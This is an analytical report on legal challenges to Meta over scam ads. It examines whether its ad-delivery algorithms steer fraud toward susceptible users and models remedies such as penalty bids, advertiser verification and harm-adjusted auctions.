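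The third condition fails if the company helped to create or develop the content. Under the "material contribution" test, the company must have contributed materially to what makes the content illegal. Roommates.com, a site for finding someone to share a home, did not meet this condition in 2008. It had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory listings by requiring users to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and by supplying the possible answers. A dating site that asked similar questions would still be protected if a member used the answers to libel someone.

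A company passes the test if it only provided "neutral tools" that others misused. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man asked about heroin on a social network whose software recommended groups and alerted users to new posts. The site pointed him to a dealer's post, and he bought from the dealer and died of fentanyl poisoning. The Ninth Circuit held that the recommendations and alerts were neutral tools because the dealer and the buyer had written the posts.

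Ad delivery closely resembles the software in *Dyroff*, which also matched a person who had a dangerous interest with someone ready to exploit it. Even if an experiment proved that Meta's predictions raised the share of susceptible people among viewers of fraudulent ads, Meta could reply that the same software chooses the audience for honest ads.

A claim about the system's design might be more likely to succeed. Meta could give its predictions less weight for every new advertiser without looking at any ad, so a duty to do this would not require monitoring. A duty to keep only scam ads away from susceptible people would require Meta to work out which ads are scams, and that is much closer to what Section 230 forbids.

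### Rulings on scam ads

Christopher Calise paid for a car-engine kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen bought a toy that looked nothing like its ad. They sued Meta in 2021, alleging that the company solicited advertisers in China despite knowing that nearly 30% of their ads broke its rules. In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 blocked their claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, because Meta could avoid liability only by vetting other people's ads. The court allowed their contract claims, which are based on Meta's own promises.

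Calise and Groschen also argued that Meta had contributed to the fraud by skewing its ads toward fraudulent ones. The court rejected this argument, citing *Dyroff*. The argument was about which advertisers Meta favored rather than which users saw the ads, so the court did not directly decide whether Section 230 protects steering ads toward particular users, but its reasoning suggests that Section 230 would.

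Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the ruling, added a separate opinion urging the court to reconsider its precedents. In Nelson's view, Section 230 should give websites only the protection a bookstore has, which ends when the store knows or should know that it is distributing something unlawful. The current rule seems to encourage "willful blindness" in a company that profits from unlawful ads. Under this reading, evidence of what Meta knew would matter far more than it does now.

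Two rulings from March 2026 show when judges currently treat ad delivery as neutral. Judge Richard Seeborg issued both on the same day, in cases involving Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. The ads were part of a scheme in which fraudsters push up the price of a cheap stock and then sell their own shares. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) compares the two results.

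In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case because the tools were "content neutral on their own" and the scammers had chosen to misuse them. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's ad-writing software, Advantage+ Creative, had generated some of the false statements. Seeborg let that case continue, reasoning that words produced by Meta's software are Meta's creation even if a scammer's request inspired them.

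Seeborg relied partly on *Forrest v. Meta*, a suit by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest over scam ads that used his likeness. In 2024, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss that case under Section 230. According to passages of *Bouck* reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the *Forrest* court accepted that Meta could lose its Section 230 protection by optimizing an ad's appearance to drive engagement.

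Meta may therefore be liable for changing an ad to win more clicks, but not for finding the people most likely to click on it. That distinction is hard to apply to Meta's newer tools. The County of Santa Clara describes a "flexible" format in which an advertiser supplies up to ten images and videos and Meta's delivery system selects which to show each person. If the system shows one person a picture of a luxury car and another a picture of an unpaid bill because it predicts that each will respond, it is using the same prediction to choose both the content and the viewer.

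Seeborg nevertheless dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026 under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which bars many class actions that use state law to sue over securities fraud. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write false statements that led people to buy stock, the case was really about securities. In July another judge in the same district dismissed two similar suits, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, for the same reason. The plaintiffs in those cases had accused Meta of targeting the ads as well as helping to create them. Victims of fake shops and many cryptocurrency scams may avoid this obstacle, since the 1998 law mainly covers securities that trade on national exchanges.

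Other courts read Section 230 more narrowly. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California state appeals court held that it did not protect Facebook's alleged use of age and gender to decide who saw insurance ads, including through the delivery algorithm. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a choking challenge after TikTok showed her a video of it. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were its own expression. State courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on Section 230, so these rulings could help the governments suing Meta in state and territorial courts.

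The Ninth Circuit may also revisit its view. Two women have asked the full court to rehear their suit, which alleges that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. Meta opposes the request.

A procedural ruling could have more practical effect. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case about harmful social media design, that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's refusal to apply Section 230. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies can appeal only after the lower court has finished with the case. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) objects that both small and large services will face long and costly lawsuits. Longer lawsuits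 have an advantage for research on steering, because both sides normally have to hand over evidence before trial. Plaintiffs could ask Meta for the predicted action rates and audience data that outsiders have never seen.

### The contract appeal

The surviving part of *Calise* concerns two statements by Meta. Its terms of service said it would "take appropriate action" when it learned of harmful content, and its community standards said it removes content that defrauds people. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White ruled that these were "unambiguous and well-defined promises", as quoted in Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). White also refused to enforce a clause limiting Meta's liability because he found it unconscionable.

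Judge White permanently dismissed a claim that Meta had negligently failed to warn users (Atkins, 2025, *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads*). The Ninth Circuit had suggested that such a claim might fare better than the others. In January 2026, White allowed Meta to appeal before trial on whether its terms create an enforceable obligation, finding the question open to reasonable disagreement (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Meta Terms of Service Question in Scam Ad Suit*).

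Meta argues that its community standards are rules for users, not promises by the company. According to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*, Meta also argues that a free service can reasonably limit its liability, and that its terms "speak only in aspirational terms" about its ability to remove fraud. Judge Seeborg had used nearly the same words in *Bouck*, so two judges in the same district have read Meta's terms in opposite ways.

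Goldman makes a stronger case for Meta in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*. "Appropriate action" may be too vague to enforce, and Meta did remove the advertiser that cheated Calise, although it came back under another name. A judge who decides what Meta should have done instead is reviewing an editorial decision, which Section 230 was meant to prevent. But White's ruling also rests on the plaintiffs' allegations that Meta courted scammers and told employees to ignore accounts it knew to be fraudulent. That would be hard to call appropriate action under any definition.

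The users filed their answer in July 2026, arguing that Meta made enforceable promises and then, for profit, knowingly let scammers stay (Dinzeo, 2026, *Facebook users urge US appeals court to revive scam-ad contract claims*). A week later, six consumer and technology groups, including Tech Justice Law, supported them. The groups argue that Meta's disclaimer covers only what third parties post, not Meta's own promise to act when it learns of a scam.

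A victory for the users would not settle whether steering is lawful, because the promises concern what Meta does about a scam once it knows of it. Meta could keep those promises while its delivery system sent undetected scams to the people most likely to fall for them. Evidence of steering could still help the users' second contract claim, that Meta acted in bad faith, because knowingly sending a scam ad to people who had fallen for similar ones would be worse than failing to remove it.

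### College ads and discrimination law

Discrimination law offers a more direct way to challenge delivery. In February 2025 the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court. The group alleges that Meta's system sends ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users, and that this violates the District's human rights and consumer protection laws. It draws on the audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, which found this skew even when the advertiser chose a racially balanced audience.

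The Equal Rights Center's complaint is about who saw which ad. It alleges that the delivery itself was illegal, so the Center does not need to prove that any ad was false. This avoids one difficulty with *Suddeth*, in which the judge attributed the illegality to the scammers' false claims.

The same approach would be harder to use against scam ads because susceptibility to fraud, unlike race, is not a protected characteristic. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs alleged that scammers' ads had targeted them because of their race or national origin. Seeborg held that California's main civil rights law forbids excluding people, whereas these plaintiffs complained about an "inclusionary" practice and wished they had been left out.

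That reasoning is less of a problem for the college case. A Black user who sees the for-profit college's ad may miss the public college's, so the skew also denies that user an opportunity. Scam ads harm the people who see them, and missing one denies nobody an opportunity, so a law written against exclusion may not help a group that is shown more of them.

### What governments allege about steering

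Three governments have sued Meta over scam ads, accusing it of steering the ads to users. Each government calls the people who see the ads "vulnerable", but the three make different claims about how the ads reach those people.

| Government | Filed | Alleged steering | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Virgin Islands | December 2025 | Meta's algorithms direct each scam to the people most vulnerable to it | Reuters |
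| Santa Clara County, California | May 2026 | People who respond to a scam ad see more ads for similar scams | Reuters, and Meta's descriptions of its ad system |
| Rhode Island | October 2026 | Meta used account data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people | Reuters, in the state's announcement |

The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's algorithms choose the victims of fraudulent ads, but the only source it cites for this is the Reuters report on Meta's internal documents. Reuters made a narrower claim, about people who click on scam ads. The territory's announcement of the lawsuit, the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, differs from the complaint on who chooses the victims. It accuses Meta of allowing fraudsters to use its algorithms and data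 to target vulnerable users.

In its complaint, the territory anticipates a Section 230 defense. It says it is not trying to hold Meta liable as a publisher, and that Meta could fix the problem by redesigning its products, without editing or removing anyone's content. This resembles the argument that worked against Snap. But the territory also accuses Meta of failing to identify and ban fraudsters, which sounds much more like a claim that Meta has a duty to monitor. It is suing under two local consumer protection laws and wants penalties, Meta's improper profits and an order to stop the practices. The case also covers alleged harm to children.

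The County of Santa Clara gives the most detailed account of how steering might work. Meta's "Andromeda" software narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand candidates for each person, and larger models then predict which of those the person will respond to. The county reasons that someone who has engaged with a cryptocurrency scam is more likely to see another, as is someone who has engaged with a scam selling fake nutritional supplements.

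This is a plausible inference from how the system treats all ads, but the county offers no measurements of who saw the scams. Its heading refers to "the Most Vulnerable Victims", which goes further than its evidence about people who engage with ads. The county has a legal reason to emphasize delivery. It argues that sending scam ads to the people most likely to believe them makes Meta a participant in the fraud, not "merely" a passive publisher.

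The county could win without proving any steering. It is suing under California's false advertising and unfair competition laws, partly over Meta's own statements, such as its claim that users' safety is its "top priority". Section 230 does not protect a company's own words. The county also uses the argument from *Bouck*, alleging that Meta's software helps write scam ads, and notes that Meta's terms for these tools include a warning that the output may be misleading.

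Rhode Island sued Meta on October 22, 2026, under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, calls it the first such lawsuit by a state. The state alleges that Meta "knowingly and intentionally" used account data to help advertisers target vulnerable people who were likely to engage with scams. The state also cites Reuters for the claim that Meta knows which users are most vulnerable to scam ads, which again goes beyond what Reuters reported about clicks.

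None of these lawsuits adds independent evidence of steering to the public record. The three governments' similar accusations don't corroborate one another, because all of them trace back at least partly to one sentence by Reuters. The lawsuits could produce new evidence later if the courts order Meta to hand over its data.

### Private lawsuits

In April 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of nonprofit consumer groups, sued Meta in the District of Columbia on behalf of Facebook users there. The group accuses Meta of misleading users about its role as "a pillar of the global fraud economy" and seeks damages, Meta's illegal profits and a court order. Its case also draws on the Reuters reporting. By July the two sides were arguing over Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

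Three people who lost money to cryptocurrency scams filed a class action in San Francisco in early September 2026. They say that ads on Facebook or Instagram led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to transfer money. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's algorithms actively distribute such ads among vulnerable consumers (Kitson, *Meta sued over crypto fraud*, 2026) and accuse the company of encouraging the "creation, placement, and targeting of scam ads" (quoted in MediaPost, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*, 2026). The same phrase appears in the Santa Clara complaint filed four months earlier, so the two cases should not count as separate discoveries.

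The most specific allegation comes from Sean Evans, who sued in the same court on November 10, 2026. According to *Meta class action alleges company profits from Facebook crypto scam ads* (Richards, 2026), Evans says a Facebook ad led him to put about $50,000 into a fake investment firm. He realized it was a scam when the firm demanded a tax before he could withdraw his money. Meta's system then allegedly began showing him ads from people who offered to recover lost cryptocurrency.

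Some of these ads appeared to come from a law firm that represents Meta and used AI-generated videos of its lawyers. Evans says he took out a $100,000 loan to keep paying a man who posed as a partner in the firm. He says he lost $800,000 in all, his entire savings, and had to come out of retirement.

If this account is accurate, it is an example of the most harmful kind of steering, in which losing money to one scam leads to ads for the next. But the order of events doesn't prove that Meta's predictions caused Evans to see the recovery ads. The first group of scammers had his contact details and could have uploaded them to Facebook as a custom audience, which would be targeting by the advertiser. Evans may also have looked online for help, and advertisers could have found him that way. Meta's records could help show which explanation is right. For example, if they show that the recovery ads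 were open to all adults, a custom audience could not explain why Evans saw them.

Evans alleges that Andromeda aimed the ads at likely victims and that Meta's tools helped create the ads. His claims include negligence, breach of contract, and aiding and abetting fraud. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Calise* makes the contract claim safer than the negligence claim. Like the other plaintiffs, Evans relies heavily on Meta's internal documents. Richards, however, misdescribes the revenue limit on Meta's enforcement team as a ban on acting against any advertiser above a certain size.

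Meta has also defended itself against these suits on grounds other than Section 230. In September 2026, it asked a court to dismiss a scam-ad case, arguing that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of keeping every user from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). That argument is fair for ads Meta missed, but weaker against claims that it kept showing ads it already suspected were scams.

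### Australia, Europe and Asia

In March 2022, years before the Reuters reports, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Meta over Facebook ads that used the faces of well-known Australians to promote fake cryptocurrency investments. Its case included the allegation that Meta's algorithms helped the ads reach the users most likely to click on them. The commission said one person lost more than A$650,000. In court documents that became public in August 2024, it alleged that 58% of the cryptocurrency ads it had reviewed were possible scams or broke Meta's rules. The case had not reached trial by then.

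In 2013, Australia's High Court ruled that Google had not itself made the misleading statements in its sponsored links, because advertisers wrote them and Google only passed them on. Meta can make the same argument about scam ads. The commission argues that Meta does more than pass ads on, because it works out who is likely to respond. If an Australian court accepted this, delivery would become a reason to hold Meta liable, the opposite of the result in *Suddeth*.

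In the European Union, a company that stores other people's ads is protected from liability for them only if its role is neutral. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's highest court defined neutral as merely technical, automatic and passive. A year later, in *L'Oréal v. eBay*, it held that a marketplace could lose its protection by promoting sellers' offers or optimizing how they appeared. Neither ruling concerned software that predicts who will respond to a particular ad. A platform could cite the test because such software is automatic, and someone suing the platform could cite it because the software is hardly passive.

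Whether ad delivery is neutral matters less under the EU's Digital Services Act. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including those from their systems for selecting and presenting ads. A platform can therefore break this law through the way it delivers ads, even if it isn't liable for any single ad. The law also prohibits ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Susceptibility to fraud doesn't count as sensitive data, but the ban might cover an ad for a fake cure that a platform shows to someone because their data suggest an illness.

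In September 2025 the European Commission used the act to ask Apple, Google, Microsoft and Booking.com how they were dealing with financial scams. In December 2026 it issued preliminary findings against Meta, but these do not cover whether ad delivery steers fraudulent ads toward vulnerable people. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

Another EU law, the AI Act, comes closer to a rule against steering. It prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they distort a person's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as those designed for it, so a company could not escape it by showing the steering was unintended. But regulators would have to show that predicting a user's response to an ad amounts to exploiting a vulnerability. The act's preamble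 also states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

British and Asian rules mostly concern who may advertise and how quickly a platform must remove a scam. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closest to covering delivery, because it will require the largest services to use proportionate systems to prevent people from encountering fraudulent ads. The duty does not distinguish between wary and susceptible viewers, so a platform could comply by showing fewer fraudulent ads to everyone. It will take effect only after Ofcom, the regulator, has decided which services it covers and issued a code of practice. Taiwan requires platforms to identify their advertisers and can make platforms that fail in their duties share liability for victims' losses. Singapore ordered Meta in September 2025 to do more against scammers who impersonate officials.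 Neither country's measure regulates how a platform chooses who sees an ad.

### What courts have found and what plaintiffs only allege

The American rulings on scam ads all came before trial, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether the law would then allow the case to continue. Seeborg was accepting an allegation for the sake of argument when he wrote that Meta's software had created false statements. He also called Meta's delivery tools neutral without examining how they work, by applying a legal category to the plaintiffs' description of them.

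The courts have therefore settled mostly questions of law. In the Ninth Circuit, Section 230 blocks claims that would require Meta to vet scam ads, but not claims that Meta broke its own promises. Seeborg's ruling that algorithmic amplification is protected is a single trial judge's decision, so other judges are free to disagree. None of these rulings contains a factual finding that Meta steers scam ads toward vulnerable people, or that it doesn't.

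## What reduces the steering, and at what cost

A platform can limit the harm from scam ads by showing fewer of them or by changing who sees the rest. Suppose a scam ad gets 20,000 views, all from people with a 1% chance of falling for it, so about 200 people lose money. Removing half the views would spare about 100 of them. Showing the ad to 20,000 randomly chosen adults instead, whose average chance is 0.04%, would leave about eight victims. Companies and governments have mostly tried to reduce the number of scam ads, but their measures can also change the audience, sometimes for the worse.

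### Penalty bids

In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which charge suspected scammers more to win ad auctions if they fall short of the threshold for a ban. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that tests over the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue, according to Reuters reporting reprinted by the Pulitzer Prizes. Reuters gives no figures for either change or the size of the penalty.

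The penalty should reduce the number of scam ads that people see, but the people who still see them could be more vulnerable on average. In a model with invented numbers, a scammer advertises to a million adults and bids $20 for each person who pays. After seeing the ad, 20,000 of them have a 1% chance of paying, 80,000 have a 0.15% chance and the rest have a 0.01% chance. Rival ads are worth 2 cents a view, so the scam needs a predicted action rate of 0.1% to win. The scammer has no budget limit, and nobody sees the ad more than once.

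Now suppose the penalty halves the scammer's effective bid to $10. The ad then needs a rate of 0.2%.

| Chance of paying | People | Victims without the penalty | Victims with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.15% | 80,000 | 120 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 320 | 200 |

Exposure falls by 80%, from 100,000 people to 20,000, but the number of victims falls by only 38%. Everyone who still sees the ad belongs to the most susceptible group. Meta would have to cut the effective bid by more than 90% to protect them.

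Judging the penalty by user reports could make it look far more successful than it is. If the most susceptible people report one in every 10,000 scam ads they see and the middle group reports one in every 1,000, reports would fall from 82 to two, a 98% drop, mostly because the people who would have complained no longer see the ad. The decline Stone described is therefore weak evidence of a similar decline in victims.

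The penalty works better against a scammer with a small budget. Without the penalty, a scammer with $400 could buy 20,000 views from the most susceptible people at 2 cents each. The penalty doubles the price, so the same money buys 10,000 views, and the number of victims falls from 200 to 100.

Lawfare argues that the penalty's higher prices are as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter scammers, since "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit." In the model with no budget limit, the scammer pays Meta $2,000 for 100,000 views without the penalty and $800 for 20,000 views with it. If other advertisers pay $18 per thousand for the remaining 80,000 views, Meta collects $2,240 in all, compared with $1,800 if it bans the scammer. Stone's report of slightly lower revenue suggests that the penalty did not increase Meta's revenue in practice, but it doesn't show whether Meta would have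 earned even less from a ban.

An honest advertiser that Meta suspects of fraud also pays more. If Meta penalizes 1,000 advertisers who each have a 60% chance of being fraudsters, about 400 honest businesses will face higher prices and may reach only their most likely customers. Losing their accounts would still be much worse for them.

Meta could test the model with data from its own trials by comparing the people who saw the same suspicious ads with and without the penalty. If the penalty concentrates the ads on susceptible people, the average predicted action rate among viewers should rise, as it does in the example, from 0.32% to 1%, and conversions should fall by less than views. The size of the effect depends on how susceptibility varies across the population. If the two more susceptible groups were closer in susceptibility, a single penalty might protect both.

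### Advertiser verification

Without advertiser verification, almost anyone can advertise on Meta's platforms by giving an email address, a name and a birthdate, and scammers can open new accounts when Meta closes their old ones. An internal analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Identity checks make bans harder to evade and give police a name to investigate.

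Meta estimated that checking every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, according to a Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025). Blocking unverified advertisers could also cost up to 4.8% of revenue, or about $7.9 billion at 2024 levels. Some of the lost revenue would have come from scammers, and losing that portion would be a sign that the checks were working.

A vendor that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. If Meta passed that on, it would barely affect a shop that spends $5,000 a month on ads, but it would add at least 40% to the cost of a single $50 ad for a school concert. Honest advertisers would also have to find documents and wait for approval, and some may not want their names made public. Stone said Meta rejected the vendor because its process took too long, regardless of the price.

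In Meta's tests in Taiwan and Singapore, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29%. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported that, over a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%.

Taiwan's figures may differ from Meta's because they cover two kinds of scam that the government had specifically targeted, and because a year gives the rules more time to work. Taiwan also set up a website where citizens can report fraud, partnered with companies to detect scams, and introduced its own AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform. The ministry's figures include the effects of all these measures. Meta's 29% is probably a better guide to the effect of verification alone, though "as much as" means it is the best result rather than the average.

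The threat of fines also mattered. Taiwanese regulators told Meta they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit there. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations. A country with weaker penalties might not get the same results.

Verification does seem to stop some casual attempts. Meta's system would not let Jeff Horwitz run the Reuters test ads in Taiwan or Singapore.

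Determined scammers can get around the checks. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that fraudsters used AI to produce fake documents and could easily buy other people's accounts. Another internal analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares total amounts, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

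Meta is verifying more advertisers, and the share of its ad revenue that comes from verified ones rose from 55% in 2024 to 70% by the end of 2025. Meta (2026) set a target of 90% by the end of 2026, which would cover the highest-risk categories. The remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

A target based on revenue can leave many advertisers unchecked, because a few large companies may bring in much of the money. In November 2026 Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Türkiye and Azerbaijan, said 50% of the company's advertisers had passed verification, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). The 10% of revenue outside the target would have been about $20 billion in 2025, more than Meta's own estimate of its 2024 income from scams and banned goods. The target's success therefore depends on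 whether Meta can tell which small advertisers are low-risk.

Google began requiring verification earlier, in 2020. According to Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe*, its identity checks now cover more than 98% of the ads people see in the EU. This measure is more useful than a share of revenue because it counts what users see.

Google is also extending a stricter check for financial advertisers across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. It compares each advertiser's credentials with the national regulator's register, so a fraudster who passes an identity check with a real passport could still fail this one. Honest firms get 30 days to complete the process before Google restricts their financial ads. Google says the program has blocked or removed 327.8 million unauthorized financial ads worldwide, but it doesn't estimate how many fewer people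 lost money.

### Ads that move to other countries

Meta's system rerouted many of the ads blocked in Taiwan to other countries, and Meta's staff expected the harm to move there too. This rerouting is one reason verification cost Meta less than it might have.

The rerouting makes results from a single country misleading. Suppose Taiwan and a neighboring country each have 100 scam ads a day, and verification moves 29 of Taiwan's to the neighbor. Taiwan then has 71 and the neighbor 129. A researcher who compared the two countries would conclude that verification had cut scam ads by 45%, though the total stayed at 200.

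The number of victims might still fall a little. If the scammer was already reaching the most promising targets in each country, the extra money would go toward people slightly less likely to respond. But it could also go to a country where banks protect their customers less. Meta's documents do not include a count of victims.

Many of the newer rules still apply country by country. Meta's notice *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (Hyde-Carter, 2025) describes checks for advertisers who reach people there and meet the company's risk criteria, including those running global campaigns. In India, Meta requires advertisers of securities and investments to be registered with the securities regulator or, if exempt, to verify themselves another way (Meta, 2025). A fraudster who can't pass one country's check may be able to drop that country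 from the campaign and advertise in the others.

Even with worldwide verification, ad delivery would still help any scammer who passed the checks find people likely to respond. The European Commission's December 2026 list of possible remedies for Meta includes advertiser verification, easier reporting, better-trained reviewers and sharing warnings with banks, but none of the listed remedies would directly change how Meta chooses who sees an ad.

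### Turning off predictions for suspicious advertisers

For advertisers it suspects of fraud, Meta could use an ad's average action rate in each auction instead of the rate it predicts for that person. A scam ad would then have no advantage in auctions for susceptible people.

The effect depends on how convincing the scam is. The scam in the penalty model has an average action rate of 0.041% across the million adults, well below the 0.1% it needs, so without predictions it would win no auctions. A scam that fooled every group three times as often would average 0.123%, enough to win in every group.

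| Measure | Original scam: people exposed | Original scam: victims | Convincing scam: people exposed | Convincing scam: victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 320 | 100,000 | 960 |
| Penalty that halves the bid | 20,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 960 |
| No personal predictions | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,230 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty alone does nothing against the convincing scam, and turning off predictions alone makes matters worse by exposing everyone. Using both stops the scam completely, because the average rate is too low to overcome the penalty. Real auctions vary more, so some ads would still get through, but the two measures could work much better together than either does alone.

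A budget limit would also change the result. If the convincing scam's budget covered only 100,000 views, turning off predictions would reduce its victims from 960 to about 123, because the money would no longer go toward showing the ad to the people most likely to fall for it.

This measure would hurt honest businesses that look suspicious, especially new ones. If a shop's most likely customers have a 2% chance of buying and its average viewer has a 0.5% chance, the shop would need four times as many views for each sale without predictions. But it would keep its account, so Meta could justify using this measure on weaker suspicion than it requires for a ban.

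There is no public evidence that a platform has tried withholding personal predictions from suspicious advertisers only. In the YouTube experiment by Mai and colleagues, turning personalization off raised the share of predatory ads, but that setting also affected honest advertisers. Under a targeted restriction, honest advertisers could still bid more for likely customers, which would help them outbid scammers.

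### Ignoring conversion reports

Less drastically, Meta could keep making predictions but stop learning from the conversions that suspicious advertisers report. A fraudster's report that someone has just paid would no longer help Meta's system find similar people. Meta could also wait a month before learning from new advertisers' reports, and use them only if no serious complaints had arrived by then.

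This would weaken the feedback loop, but some steering would remain because Meta could still use an ad's content and users' histories. It would probably help most against long-running campaigns and groups of related ads whose results the system combines.

The delay would hurt honest new businesses. A wedding dress shop might get many clicks from people who enjoy looking at dresses, and without sales reports the system would take longer to find people who are getting married. Apple's limit on tracking reduced conversion data for many advertisers at once, so it does not show what would happen if only suspicious advertisers could not use theirs. No platform has published a test of such a restriction.

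### Protecting people who have clicked on a scam

Clicking on one scam ad tends to bring more of them, so when Meta removes an ad as fraudulent, it could delete the click from the history it uses to predict the interests of everyone who clicked. It could also limit how many ads from unverified or suspicious advertisers these people see for the next few months.

Limiting how often each person sees the same ad would do little. In the Facebook panel that Ali and colleagues studied, only about 5% of ads appeared more than three times to the same participant. A useful limit would have to cover similar ads from different advertisers, since a scammer can run many versions of one offer.

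The benefit could be large because the limit would focus on a small group. Suppose 2% of users have clicked on a scam ad, and they see three times as many scam ads as other people and are ten times as likely to lose money on each one. Reducing their exposure to the normal level would remove only 4% of all scam ad views but prevent 25% of the losses. If all the removed ads went to other users instead, the limit would still prevent about 23% of the losses.

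Honest banks and brokers might lose some customers, because people who click on fake investments may also want real ones. Meta could limit this loss by exempting licensed advertisers. It would also have to keep the list of clickers out of its advertising tools, since fraudsters would pay to use the list.

Meta warns people about suspicious friend requests and offers to review Messenger chats that may contain a scam, but it has not announced a similar protection for people who click on scam ads.

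### Adding predicted harm to the auction

The most direct change would be to subtract expected harm from an ad's score. If *q* is the chance that the advertiser is a fraudster and *L* is what a person would lose by acting on a fraudulent ad, the rule could be:

total value = (bid − *q* × *L*) × predicted action rate + quality score

This reduces steering only if *L* varies from person to person. If Meta thinks there is a 1% chance that the scam advertiser in the penalty model is a fraudster, and assumes that every victim would lose $1,000, the harm term is $10. This reduces the bid from $20 to $10 for everyone, exactly as the penalty did, and the 20,000 most susceptible people still see the ad.

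Suppose Meta can predict that victims in the most susceptible group would lose $2,000 each and other victims $500. The harm term cancels the entire bid for the most susceptible group. For everyone else, the bid falls to $15, which is still enough to reach the middle group.

| Measure | People exposed | Victims | Total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 320 | $460,000 |
| Penalty, or the same harm term for everyone | 20,000 | 200 | $400,000 |
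| Harm term that varies by person | 80,000 | 120 | $60,000 |

The last option shows the ad to four times as many people as the penalty does but reduces losses far more. A regulator who counted only scam ads would choose the penalty, although it prevents just 13% of the losses.

The harm term would lower an honest advertiser's bid according to how risky the advertiser looked. With a 0.1% estimated chance of fraud, a $20 bid would fall by 10% for the most susceptible people and by 2.5% for others. The most susceptible people might therefore see fewer ads for honest financial products.

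The harder problem for Meta would be estimating who is easy to defraud and how much they could lose. Banks have some of the necessary data, but many customers would object if banks shared it for this purpose. The estimates would also be dangerous, because a mistake in how Meta used them could help fraudulent ads reach the people they were meant to protect. Meta's quality score already lets users' interests affect the auction, but there is no public evidence that any platform subtracts predicted fraud losses when ranking ads.

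### The precedent in housing ads

Meta has already constrained its delivery system for another purpose. In June 2022 the US government accused it of discrimination in housing ads, alleging that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. According to the Justice Department's summary of the case, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled by paying a $115,054 penalty, then the legal maximum, and building the Variance Reduction System. It later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

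Once a housing ad starts running, the system repeatedly measures its delivery skew. If women are seeing the ad too rarely, for example, the system can raise the advertiser's bid for users who are likely to narrow the gap. The software that adjusts the bids doesn't receive any individual's race or gender. Meta estimates race from surnames and zip codes and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

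The system met its targets from May to August 2024, according to *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a review by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that monitored the settlement. The table shows the share of housing ads with at least 300 views that stayed within each limit on delivery skew.

| Limit on skew | Required share of ads | Actual share of ads |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% |
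| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% |

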